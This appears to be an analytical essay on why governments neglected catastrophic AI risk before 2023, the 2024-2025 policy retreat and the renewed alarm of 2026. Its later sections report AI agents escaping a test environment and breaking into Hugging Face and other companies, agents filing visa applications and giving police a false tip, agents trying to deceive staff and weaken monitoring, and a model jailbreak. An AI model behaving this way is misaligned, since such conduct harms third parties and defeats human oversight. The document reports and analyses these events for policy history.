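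Before 2023, all four governments had been nearly silent on catastrophic AI risk. The 2016 White House report and the European Parliament's deleted sentence are exceptions, but no government had a programme on it. Explanations that depend on democracy cannot account for China, whose leaders do not face competitive elections and had no reason to wait for voters to care. American companies' lobbying in Washington and Brussels cannot explain China's silence either, and AI ethics campaigners had not kept effective altruists out of Beijing's ministries. Two possible explanations apply to all four governments. There was no AI system that a non-specialist could try and find impressive, and most AI researchers thought human-level AI was decades away.

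This is weak evidence for those two explanations, because the four governments may have been silent for different reasons. Chinese planners in 2017 may have ignored general AI because they wanted factories to use narrow AI, while European legislators removed a warning they had read and discussed. The Chinese case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because what China's leaders meant by "risk" in 2023 was mostly political. If they never seriously took up catastrophic risk, whatever explains their silence on it in 2023 should also explain their earlier silence.

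The four cases are also connected. G7 governments had been issuing joint statements on AI since 2016, mostly about its benefits, so part of the West's silence on catastrophic risk was collective. In 2023 the EU's threshold came from British researchers, a phrase in the recitals of its AI Act came from Bletchley, and the G7 code came largely from American promises. Britain and China differ in political system, size and industry, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered for a given choice. All four governments also responded. A better test of what a shock can do by itself would be a country that had its own AI researchers, and whose ministers saw the same chatbot and heard the same warnings but did nothing.

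## The retreat of 2024–2025 and the renewed alarm of 2026

The British, American, EU and Chinese governments differed in too many ways in 2023 for a comparison between them to isolate one cause of the turn. Following governments over the next three years helps, because some of the suspected causes changed again while others did not. From the autumn of 2024, officials dropped or weakened several measures against catastrophic AI risk. In 2026 the American government, which had become the most dismissive of the risk, revived some of the measures it had dropped.

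### Reversals from Sacramento to Paris

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Its supporters wanted to stop people from using large AI models for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). Developers would have had to send safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They could also have been liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Much of Silicon Valley had opposed it, including OpenAI, whose chief executive had told the Senate sixteen months earlier that AI should be licensed.

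In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that there was a problem to solve. In 2018, by contrast, a House of Lords committee had called such fears exaggerated. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which gave him an economic reason to be careful about regulating them.

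President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th of 78 cancelled actions, between orders on vaccination rules for federal workers and on sanctions related to the West Bank. His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and the burden of regulation, none of them specific to AI. He seems to have been undoing Biden's work more than responding to arguments about catastrophic AI risk. Three days later he signed his own AI order. According to ETO's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by a Georgetown University research project, he wanted AI systems free from ideological bias, and officials had to suspend or revise anything done under Biden's order that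 conflicted with the new policy.

The summit series that began at Bletchley continued in Paris in February 2025, with a meeting the French hosts called the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told attendees that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column from spring 2026, he also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration, which, Kraus notes, dealt with AI ethics. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address national security, so Britain's refusal is weaker evidence of lost interest than America's.

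Soon afterwards, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Its new tasks included guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

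In Britain, Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By August 2025, Kraus writes, ministers had published an action plan on AI's opportunities but were still delaying legislation.

International statements changed as well. Kraus found that the G7's statement on AI from its 2025 summit does not contain the word "safety", whereas in 2023 the group had recommended testing models for the ability to copy themselves. In December 2025 Trump's administration also loosened controls on chip sales to China by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), written for the website Tech Policy Press.

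### What survived

Both institutes kept testing models under their new names. Yoshua Bengio's team published its first full scientific report in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply that August, although the European Commission had withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI and Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in implementing the AI Act.

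On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require them to be able to shut their models down. Newsom had accepted the danger on both occasions, so the main change was in how much companies would have to do.

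Officials mostly kept work they could describe as security and gave up work on bias and misinformation. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Commerce Department's guidance on AI risk. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship". Kraus concludes that some Republicans hear "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Biden had covered discrimination and biological weapons in the same executive order, which probably helped him with civil rights groups in 2023 but made the whole order easier for Trump to dismiss in 2025.

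### Better models and less concern

AI companies kept improving their models during the retreat. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, seventeen days before Newsom's veto. On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones. If governments had neglected catastrophic risk only because they lacked evidence of capability, models like these should have made them more worried, but they became less worried. Evidence of capability was therefore not enough to sustain official concern, though it may have helped start it.

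R1 may even have reduced concern, because it convinced many Americans that China was close behind. An influential Trump donor called the model "AI's Sputnik moment", and six months later Trump spoke at a Washington event called "Winning the AI Race". By then, Kraus reports, OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion a year in recurring revenue. Officials who learned in 2025 that AI was more capable than expected also learned that it was more profitable and that a rival state might take the lead.

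A defender of the evidence explanation can reply that general ability is poor evidence of danger. By early 2025 the public had used chatbots for over two years without a disaster, and a minister could reasonably have become less worried. On this narrower version, officials respond to specific dangerous abilities that they can check, so they should become alarmed again when a model shows one. The events of 2026 fit that prediction well, though it is easier to come up with now than it would have been in 2023.

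### A correction, a wave or a choice of leaders

The retreat allows three readings of 2023. Governments may have corrected a mistake for good, despite later setbacks. They may have been responding to a surge of attention that was bound to pass. Or the turn may have depended on particular leaders, above all Rishi Sunak, who lost office in July 2024, and Joe Biden, who left in January 2025.

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account of such waves in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on public concern about the environment. In his issue-attention cycle, experts worry about a problem for years before a dramatic event alarms the public, which at first expects a quick solution. People then learn what the solution would cost and who benefits from leaving things as they are. They become discouraged or bored and turn to another issue. The agencies founded during the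 alarm usually outlive it. The problem may regain public interest from time to time, and it tends to receive more attention than it did before the cycle began.

Much of the record fits Downs's issue-attention cycle. Specialists worried about AI risk long before ChatGPT, when almost nobody else did. The costs of regulation became clear when European ministers considered its effect on Mistral and Californian companies read SB 1047, and by 2025 attention had moved to the race with China. The survival of the institutes doesn't show whether the concern was a passing wave or a lasting correction, because either would leave institutions behind. But Downs was writing about the public, and voters had hardly ever named AI as a leading problem, so there was no wave of public concern to recede. His cycle better describes the attention of officials, journalists and companies.

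The explanation from leaders fits the American reversal closely, since Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of replacing him. It fits other places less well:

- In Britain, the party that replaced Sunak's had promised stricter rules than he had, and then did not introduce them.
- In California, the same governor vetoed one frontier AI law and signed another a year later.
- In France, Emmanuel Macron was president when his government proposed duties on general-purpose AI in 2022 and when it opposed them in 2023.
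- Ursula von der Leyen, who read the extinction statement aloud in 2023, still led the European Commission when it withdrew the liability proposal.

One leader can also influence several governments. The Trump administration lobbied against implementing the EU's AI Act and threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules, so some of the European caution of 2025 may have been a response to US pressure. But the French objections came a year before Trump's election. Kraus also blames lobbying and companies' fear of missing out, which were already strong in 2023.

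If the choice of leader had decided American policy, official concern should not have returned while Trump was president.

### Mythos and the spring of 2026

The Trump administration had reason to distrust Anthropic, which would not drop its limits on military uses of its Claude models. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Lau and Frame, 2026, *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the administration sought to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

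That spring, Anthropic gave about 50 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. It identified more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in one month. The National Security Agency began using it to search Microsoft's products for weaknesses. Platformer reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 120 companies, and that officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release, an idea they had mocked when it was Biden's. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. CAISI, the institute that Lutnick had renamed less than a year earlier, would review them.

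On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Mintz, 2026). He asked developers to submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and told security agencies to develop classified tests. Developers did not have to comply. Even so, Lau, Frame and Lennett judge in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the order went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry.

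About two weeks later the administration went further. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing them. The administration then imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not reliably identify foreign users, so it removed public access everywhere. On 26 June the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. In a letter to Anthropic, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider.

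There is good evidence that officials were responding to what the models could do, though they may have been punishing a company they disliked. The White House also asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the government, to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so for about two weeks.

Two other things had changed at the same time. David Sacks, who had complained of a "doomer industrial complex", had recently left as the White House's AI adviser, and opposition to data centres was growing among Trump's own voters. Sacks's departure may have made the policy change easier, although Trump, Vance and Lutnick all remained. Anger about data centres is unlikely to have led officials to design classified cyber tests.

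The spring of 2026 is therefore better evidence than the spring of 2023 that a demonstrated AI ability can change a government's mind. The president and most of his senior officials had rejected AI safety a year earlier, and they disliked the company whose model changed their policy. This counts heavily against the ideas that policy depends entirely on who governs and that officials can be persuaded only by experts they admire.

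Officials acted on the cyber risk from advanced AI because it resembled a threat they already handled, much as they had with the chip controls of 2022. ETO's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026) lists the cyber defence of government systems first among the priorities in Trump's June order. The government already had agencies that looked for software flaws every day, and they could try Mythos for themselves. Officials' concern about cyberattacks doesn't show that they had come to believe AI might escape human control.

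The institutions created in 2023 also mattered. CAISI had partnerships with the leading developers, and the *New York Times* reported that the review might resemble one being developed in Britain. Officials who had dismissed the earlier policy could still use the testers and proposals it had produced. This supports Kingdon's view that governments act quickly when they have a ready solution.

### From the Hugging Face breach to the accord

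In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI software. Most of the dates below come from *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (both Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 July | The White House launches Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models find. |
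| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
| 17 July | Bloomberg reports that the administration is considering an independent regulator to vet AI models. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its own models were responsible. |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. |
| 28 July | More than 1,000 employees of AI companies ask for the option to "buy time". |
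| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three companies during tests. |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigns and accuses the companies of "gambling with our lives". |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on the industry to slow its progress, and Sam Altman agrees. |
| 19 September | Trump announces an "AI Force" and promises not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. |
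| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models. |
| 29 September | Trump and the heads of six companies sign a voluntary accord. |

Some of the official response began before the breach became public. Trump had called for the clearinghouse in June, and discussions about a regulator were under way four days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. The Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI's announcement, but its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, had probably drafted most of it earlier, since its wording seems designed for other accidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

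By September the debate had moved from cybersecurity to the loss of human control. Trump at first called the warnings a "hoax", and on 19 September he blamed Democrats for public concern about AI. Ten days later he signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors, and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

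The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino stresses in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The accord is more specific about auditing than the July 2023 commitments, but like them it carries no legal penalty. Meanwhile, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

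The June export controls are better evidence of Trump's views than his signature on the accord. The controls provoked a lawsuit and complaints from members of both parties. The accord required almost nothing of him, and Amodei and Altman had already promised to give outside evaluators access to their companies. The administration acted forcefully when it saw a cyber danger it understood, but left the companies to police themselves when the concern was agents slipping out of control.

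The causes of the accord are hard to separate. Within three weeks, a researcher had resigned, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had joined Altman in endorsing Amodei's call to slow down, companies had admitted that their agents had probed government websites, and OpenAI had paused training. Congressional elections were five weeks away. The companies' motives were also mixed. Subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had broken competition law by coordinating a slowdown, so the four may have welcomed an agreement signed by the president. Any of these could have mattered, as could any of the events that came close together in May 2023.

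The warnings alone do not seem to have led Trump to agree to safeguards. The employees' July letter came from people with direct knowledge of the newest models, but he was still dismissing such fears in September. By the time he signed, company heads were asking for restraint and his own agencies had websites to protect. Fear of ridicule explains little here, because Trump agreed to the safeguards even though he had called the danger a hoax.

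### After the accord

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). British diplomats had preferred "frontier AI" in 2023. Trump's order took a term for machines that surpass people and made it the official name for any AI, so an official's use of it no longer shows what they believe about the future. The American institute took its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

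On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance, who had scorned safety worries in Paris, is a member. The force's tasks include "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*.

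The incidents continued. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes Anthropic agents that applied for visas on a State Department website and gave Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken its monitoring systems. On 16 October the renamed institute and two security agencies recommended ten practices to developers, including limiting agents' access to tools and networks and keeping monitoring systems out of their reach. The practices are also voluntary, but they address loss of control more directly than anything in the June order. Governments elsewhere were also worried. In September, 20 governments and the EU adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists it alongside a new Chinese framework for AI safety.

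Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the poll asked about both together, we can't tell how many of these voters feared a catastrophe and how many objected to a data centre near their home. Voters may nonetheless have more influence on AI policy in 2027 than they did in 2023.

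Legislators were still arguing over how strict a law should be. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if it could foresee an imminent disaster that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, and the company agreed to reconsider the thresholds. In November Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, proposed changing it so that states could keep stricter laws such as SB 53. Anthropic had asked for mandatory testing in June, so its October draft is another case of a company that wanted both to be regulated and to set the limits of that regulation.

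On 3 December administration officials met the companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from reaching computer systems "in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents did when they got into Hugging Face. Clayton's assessment of AI's risks and opportunities is due at about the same time, within 120 days of his appointment.

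## How participants, journalists and scholars explain the neglect

By late 2026 many participants in the 2023 turn had discussed it publicly, and some had explained why governments had not acted earlier. They know things that published documents leave out, such as who said what in private meetings. But they spoke with hindsight, and most had something to gain from a particular version of events. Their accounts are most useful when something written before 2023 supports them, or when speakers admit something that reflects badly on them.

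### What the insiders blame

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House, explains the neglect mainly by who understood the technology and when. In his ChinaTalk interview, he says the scaling research of 2020 convinced a few specialists. ChatGPT reached a much wider audience, and a 2023 *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose reached more people without technical training. He also says understanding was not enough. He and others had written about the theory behind the chip controls by 2019 and 2020, but getting the agencies to act took from 2021 until October 2022. If he is right, part of the neglect was the ordinary delay between officials becoming convinced and the government acting.

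Buchanan has a personal stake in this account. His chip controls look wiser the more AI matters, and he now advises Anthropic, whose founders wrote the paper he calls probably the strongest technical signal. But his 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article predates the controls, and he is modest about the years before it, saying that in 2014 and 2015 he "simply found it intriguing" and did not know where AI was heading.

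Matt Clifford, who prepared the Bletchley summit for Rishi Sunak, stresses that private companies were building the technology. He told TIME in 2024 that governments had protocols for communicating with one another, but none for communicating with OpenAI and Anthropic until 2023. Sunak makes a similar point in *AI's Mythos Moment*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast *Tools and Weapons*, hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which governments developed themselves. Buchanan says AI is probably the first revolutionary technology since the railways to come almost entirely from the private sector.

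Private development could explain why few officials noticed the evidence of 2020, because a state that builds a technology employs people who understand it. It cannot explain why governments acted in 2023, because private companies already led the field in 2019. The agreement between the three men is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Clifford worked for Sunak, and Sunak and Buchanan both advise Anthropic.

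Other insiders emphasise the state's lack of skill. Ian Hogarth's best evidence was that he found only one frontier AI researcher in the British technology department in 2023, which also helped him argue for hiring more. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2024 that two years earlier he would have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong". His low expectations are more informative than his praise for the British institute's speed, because his company works closely with the institute. If people at the laboratories thought in 2022 that governments would do the job badly, they had little reason to ask for government tests.

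Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's former chief adviser, blames the British state in general. His 2019 blog post *On the referendum #31* opens with a warning from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that rational systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and replicate. Cummings argues that management limits governments' use of new technologies more than the technology itself does. He later told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the Cabinet Office and Downing Street were still arguing, four years on, about whether to use Google Docs or Microsoft Teams, and had recently decided to pay consultants millions of pounds to study the question for a year. In an essay on the centre of government, Cummings (2025) calls the state's core institutions "pathological".

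This diagnosis covers pandemics and defence procurement as well as AI, so it doesn't explain why officials created a centre for data ethics in 2018 but nothing for catastrophic AI risk. The same state founded an AI taskforce in spring 2023. Cummings could reply that the taskforce succeeded because it avoided the usual bureaucracy. Sunak says he set up the institute "a little bit apart from government", and Clifford told ChinaTalk that it had escaped many of the normal bureaucratic frictions.

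That reply raises the question of why Cummings did not build something similar when he was in Downing Street. In his statement to Britain's Covid inquiry, Cummings (2023) complains that over 99% of media coverage gave a false idea of how he had spent 2020, and he lists science funding, the civil service, national security and military procurement among his concerns. If he had time for those, the time taken up by Brexit and the pandemic is a weaker excuse for neglecting AI safety.

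### Two accounts of one meeting

The sharpest factual conflict is over who raised the risks of AI at the Downing Street meeting of 24 May 2023. Sunak told Smith that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei came to tell him that the technology was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for its risks. He says he thought about this overnight and told his staff the next day that they had to do something. TIME, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak raised the risks himself and surprised his visitors.

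The joint statement issued after the meeting does not record whether Sunak or the company heads brought up the danger. If the company heads did, they helped directly to cause the British turn, and Sunak may have thought little about the subject before then. If Sunak did, something had already worried him, such as the researchers' warnings, the pause letter or a briefing by his officials. New Statesman reports that Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. If that was a separate, earlier conversation, both versions could be partly true, because Sunak could have raised a concern he got from one of his visitors.

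The speakers' interests do not show which of the two versions is right. Sunak's version credits his visitors with raising the alarm, which would normally make it more believable. But he now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and he was speaking to Microsoft's president. Two months earlier, according to Fortune (2026), he had told chief executives that his work with two technology companies had left him "even more convinced" of how much and how quickly AI would change things. TIME's sources may have been officials who wanted their prime minister to look well prepared.

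Sunak also misremembered at least one detail. He thought the only other time the three men had appeared together was at a congressional hearing. Altman testified to the Senate that May, but neither Hassabis nor Amodei testified with him. Sunak said he was speaking "from memory", and the slip does not discredit the rest of his account, but it shows how easily he could have attached a remark from one conversation to another.

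There are also three versions of how the summit began. Sunak says he had the idea after the meeting, TIME reports that he invited the chief executives to the summit during the meeting, and Ritchie and colleagues write, citing a 2024 press report, that the chief executives argued that Britain could lead one. TIME's account would suggest that British officials were planning the summit before the chief executives arrived, and that Sunak has shortened the story.

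The accounts of China's invitation are more consistent. Ciaran Martin, the former cyber security chief who attended the summit, presumed Sunak had secured American consent before inviting Beijing. Sunak now says he discussed the invitation with President Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Jake Sullivan. He adds that leaving China out would probably have been "the path of least resistance".

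### Writers outside government

Journalists depend on insiders, who choose what to tell them. Billy Perrigo, who wrote TIME's account of the British institute, had informants in or close to government, and people who give a reporter access usually hope for a sympathetic story. But he also printed unflattering details, such as officials' private admission that asking the companies for model weights had been a mistake. He had also exposed OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, so he was not simply repeating the companies' case. He gives a good account of how Britain acted after ChatGPT, but says little about why it had not acted before.

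Two books on the laboratories focus more on who gains from powerful AI than on how ministries work. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) follows the rivalry between Altman and Hassabis and argues that their early ideals gave way to the interests of Microsoft and Google. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) compares OpenAI to a colonial empire and treats those who predict doom and those who promise abundance as believers in the same quest for AGI. Both books support the suspicion that company heads used the alarm of 2023 to their advantage, but they are weaker evidence about officials who were silent in 2018.

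Ritchie and colleagues give the fullest scholarly account of British policy. They argue that legislators before 2022 focused on immediate concerns such as bias, that governments after the Brexit vote wanted growth and light rules, and that ChatGPT intensified worries about this approach. Their evidence is mostly published documents, which anyone can check. They credit the policy turn mostly to ChatGPT's launch and the Prime Minister's interest, although they might be expected to exaggerate their own field's influence. One of them, Markus Anderljung, co-wrote the 2023 paper on "frontier" regulation that they describe as part of the story, and they recommend a new regulator for the most advanced models.

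### Critics who see no real turn

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, denies that there was much neglect to explain. In his view, policymakers were already dealing with the real risks before 2023, and AI companies then distracted them. He does not claim to have found a plot, and thinks it more likely that company heads noticed how powerful the story of catastrophic AI risk was and pushed it, and that politicians and journalists found it easier to grasp than statistical bias.

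Kayser-Bril's main evidence for deliberate distraction is his claim that Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop, a proposed transport system of passenger capsules, in 2013 to stop plans for a high-speed train in California. Even if true, this shows only that one executive used such a tactic on a different subject. Kayser-Bril's simpler claim, that politicians took up extinction because it makes a better story, is more plausible. But the story was just as good when Stephen Hawking told it in 2014, and governments did little then.

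Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reach the opposite conclusion about the danger, but they also argue that no government had come close to a serious response as of August 2025. They make this argument in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They often meet policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their AI under control, and people in the industry who think regulation will solve the problem. Their example from the industry is Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as it grew. An adviser also told them in June 2025 that most members of Congress seemed not to believe the companies' claims to be working on superintelligence.

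This explanation is useful because it accounts for how each side can know about the danger and still do nothing. It fits the accord of September 2026, in which the government largely left the companies to police themselves while company leaders were asking for restraint, but not the export controls of June 2026, when officials overruled a company that thought its model was safe enough to leave on the market.

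Yudkowsky also has an earlier prediction to defend. In 2017 he argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event that would make it socially acceptable for everyone to act at once. The events of 2023 partly contradict him, since they made it acceptable for heads of government to discuss extinction. He can maintain his prediction if he treats their speeches and institutes as unserious. But unlike most of the people who now explain the turn, he made his prediction before it happened. He and Soares also want a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, and nothing governments did in 2023 would count as serious by that standard.

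### What hindsight does to a memory

People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. They also describe the past in present-day terms. In 2026 Sunak called the body he had founded the "AI security institute", a name it got only in 2025. He said its agreed task was to look for cyber, biological, nuclear and other threats to national security. He added that some people elsewhere had broadened the safety agenda to social questions, "and it's not what we did in the UK". But his instructions to the institute in October 2023 had covered bias and misinformation.

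Sunak may sincerely remember the security work best because it is the part that survived. His newer account also suits an audience in 2026, when the American government had come to accept AI testing for security but still distrusted work on bias. The interview alone does not show how broad the British programme had been.

Writers with nothing to defend make similar mistakes. TIME's 2024 profile of Clifford describes him helping in the spring of 2023 to design a taskforce "to lead AI safety research", but safety research became its focus only in June. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the United States was "perhaps anticipating the release of ChatGPT" when it introduced its chip controls in October 2022. The two events seem connected only because ChatGPT later became famous. The suggestion is unlikely to be right, because Buchanan's group had been working on the controls since 2021.

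Cummings's case shows why participants' claims about their own foresight need checking. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) recalls the criticism he received for adding a reference to a coronavirus to an old blog post after the pandemic had begun. A parliamentary committee later quoted his claim that he had warned about the dangers of pandemics "for years". He had in fact written about pandemics, but the edit made a fair claim look more impressive than it was. His 2019 post on AGI safety is more reliable evidence because an independent website kept a copy.

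A historian should therefore rely first on texts whose dates are certain, such as Buchanan's 2020 article or Jamie Baker's 2021 proposal for using the Defense Production Act. These texts show that a few people had thought about powerful AI before the public did, but not how many of their colleagues had read the texts or agreed with them.

### What nobody says about himself

None of the participants says he heard the warnings before 2023 and thought them silly, or believed them and kept quiet for fear of looking foolish. They attribute these reactions to other people. Sunak remembers civil servants who were nervous about organising a global summit in six months. Cummings attributes the mockery to professors and columnists in *Snippets 10*, written the week the pause letter appeared. He retells Otto von Bismarck's rise to power in Prussia in 1862 as the story of a superintelligence. Experts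 call it impossible, laughable and easy to switch off, and a king who is losing a political fight gives it power anyway.

Clifford's conduct in June 2023 is the closest thing to first-hand evidence of embarrassment. He told TalkTV that even the short-term risks of AI were "pretty scary", and headlines followed about AI killing many people within two years. The engineering institution IET reported that he then said the headlines did not reflect his views. He may only have been correcting an exaggeration. But if a prime minister's adviser still had to distance himself from talk of mass death after the extinction statement, a junior official would have found it harder to raise the subject in 2019.

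Nobody admits to giving in to the companies either. Buchanan calls lobbying an undeniable part of American government decision-making but says his team mostly resisted it. He gives the example of Nvidia, which disliked the chip controls and failed to stop them. Sunak does not mention ambition, but *After the AI summit, Rishi Sunak has a potential legacy to cite* (politics.co.uk, 2023) treated the summit as a possible legacy for him. The Institute for Government thought people should take him at his word that the subject mattered, because a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes. Both could be right, since a politician can want a legacy in a cause he believes in.

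The accounts are also lopsided because interviewers have mostly talked to people who acted. The officials who asked regulators in 2022 to avoid "hypothetical" risks are largely missing. They could say whether they had rejected the argument, postponed it or never considered it. Without them, the published recollections probably overstate the role of ignorance and understate that of deliberate rejection.

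Martin suggests a more respectable reason for scepticism. Writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, he says that a decade or two earlier governments warned in good faith of a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and neglected the software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. He offers this as advice for the future, so it is only indirect evidence about the past. But officials who remembered those warnings had good reason to discount the next prediction of a technological catastrophe. One difficulty with this explanation is that the American officials who took powerful AI most seriously before 2023 worked on national security.

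### When the archives open

Most of the official papers that researchers could use to test these accounts are still closed. Britain's Public Records Act requires departments to transfer records selected for preservation to the National Archives within 20 years, though they can get permission to keep sensitive ones for longer. In the United States, the Presidential Records Act lets people request a president's papers five years after he leaves office. A departing president can restrict some categories, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years, and classified papers can stay closed even longer.

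| Records | When they open | What they could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Obama White House, 2016 | Requests since January 2022; limits on confidential advice end by January 2029 | Whether officials who advised waiting privately doubted that AGI was decades away |
| First Trump White House, 2017–2021 | Requests since January 2026; limits end by January 2033 | Whether anyone kept watching for the 2016 milestones, or noticed GPT-3 |
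| Biden White House, 2021–2025 | Requests from January 2030; limits end by January 2037 | Whether fear of catastrophe influenced the chip controls, and who put loss of control into the 2023 order |
| British files from 2018 | By the end of 2038 | Why ministers took no steps on superintelligence after the Lords report |
| British files from 2019 and 2020 | By the end of 2039 and 2040 | Whether Cummings proposed anything on AGI, and who refused |
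| British files from 2023 | By the end of 2043 | Who raised the risks on 24 May, and when officials began planning a summit |

The British files from 2023 should be the most informative about the turn. A private secretary normally takes a note of a prime minister's meeting, and any note of the 24 May meeting would show who raised the risks first. The briefing papers might show whether Sunak had already seen the extinction statement. Drafts of the March white paper could show who proposed its sentence on existential risk and whether anyone tried to remove it.

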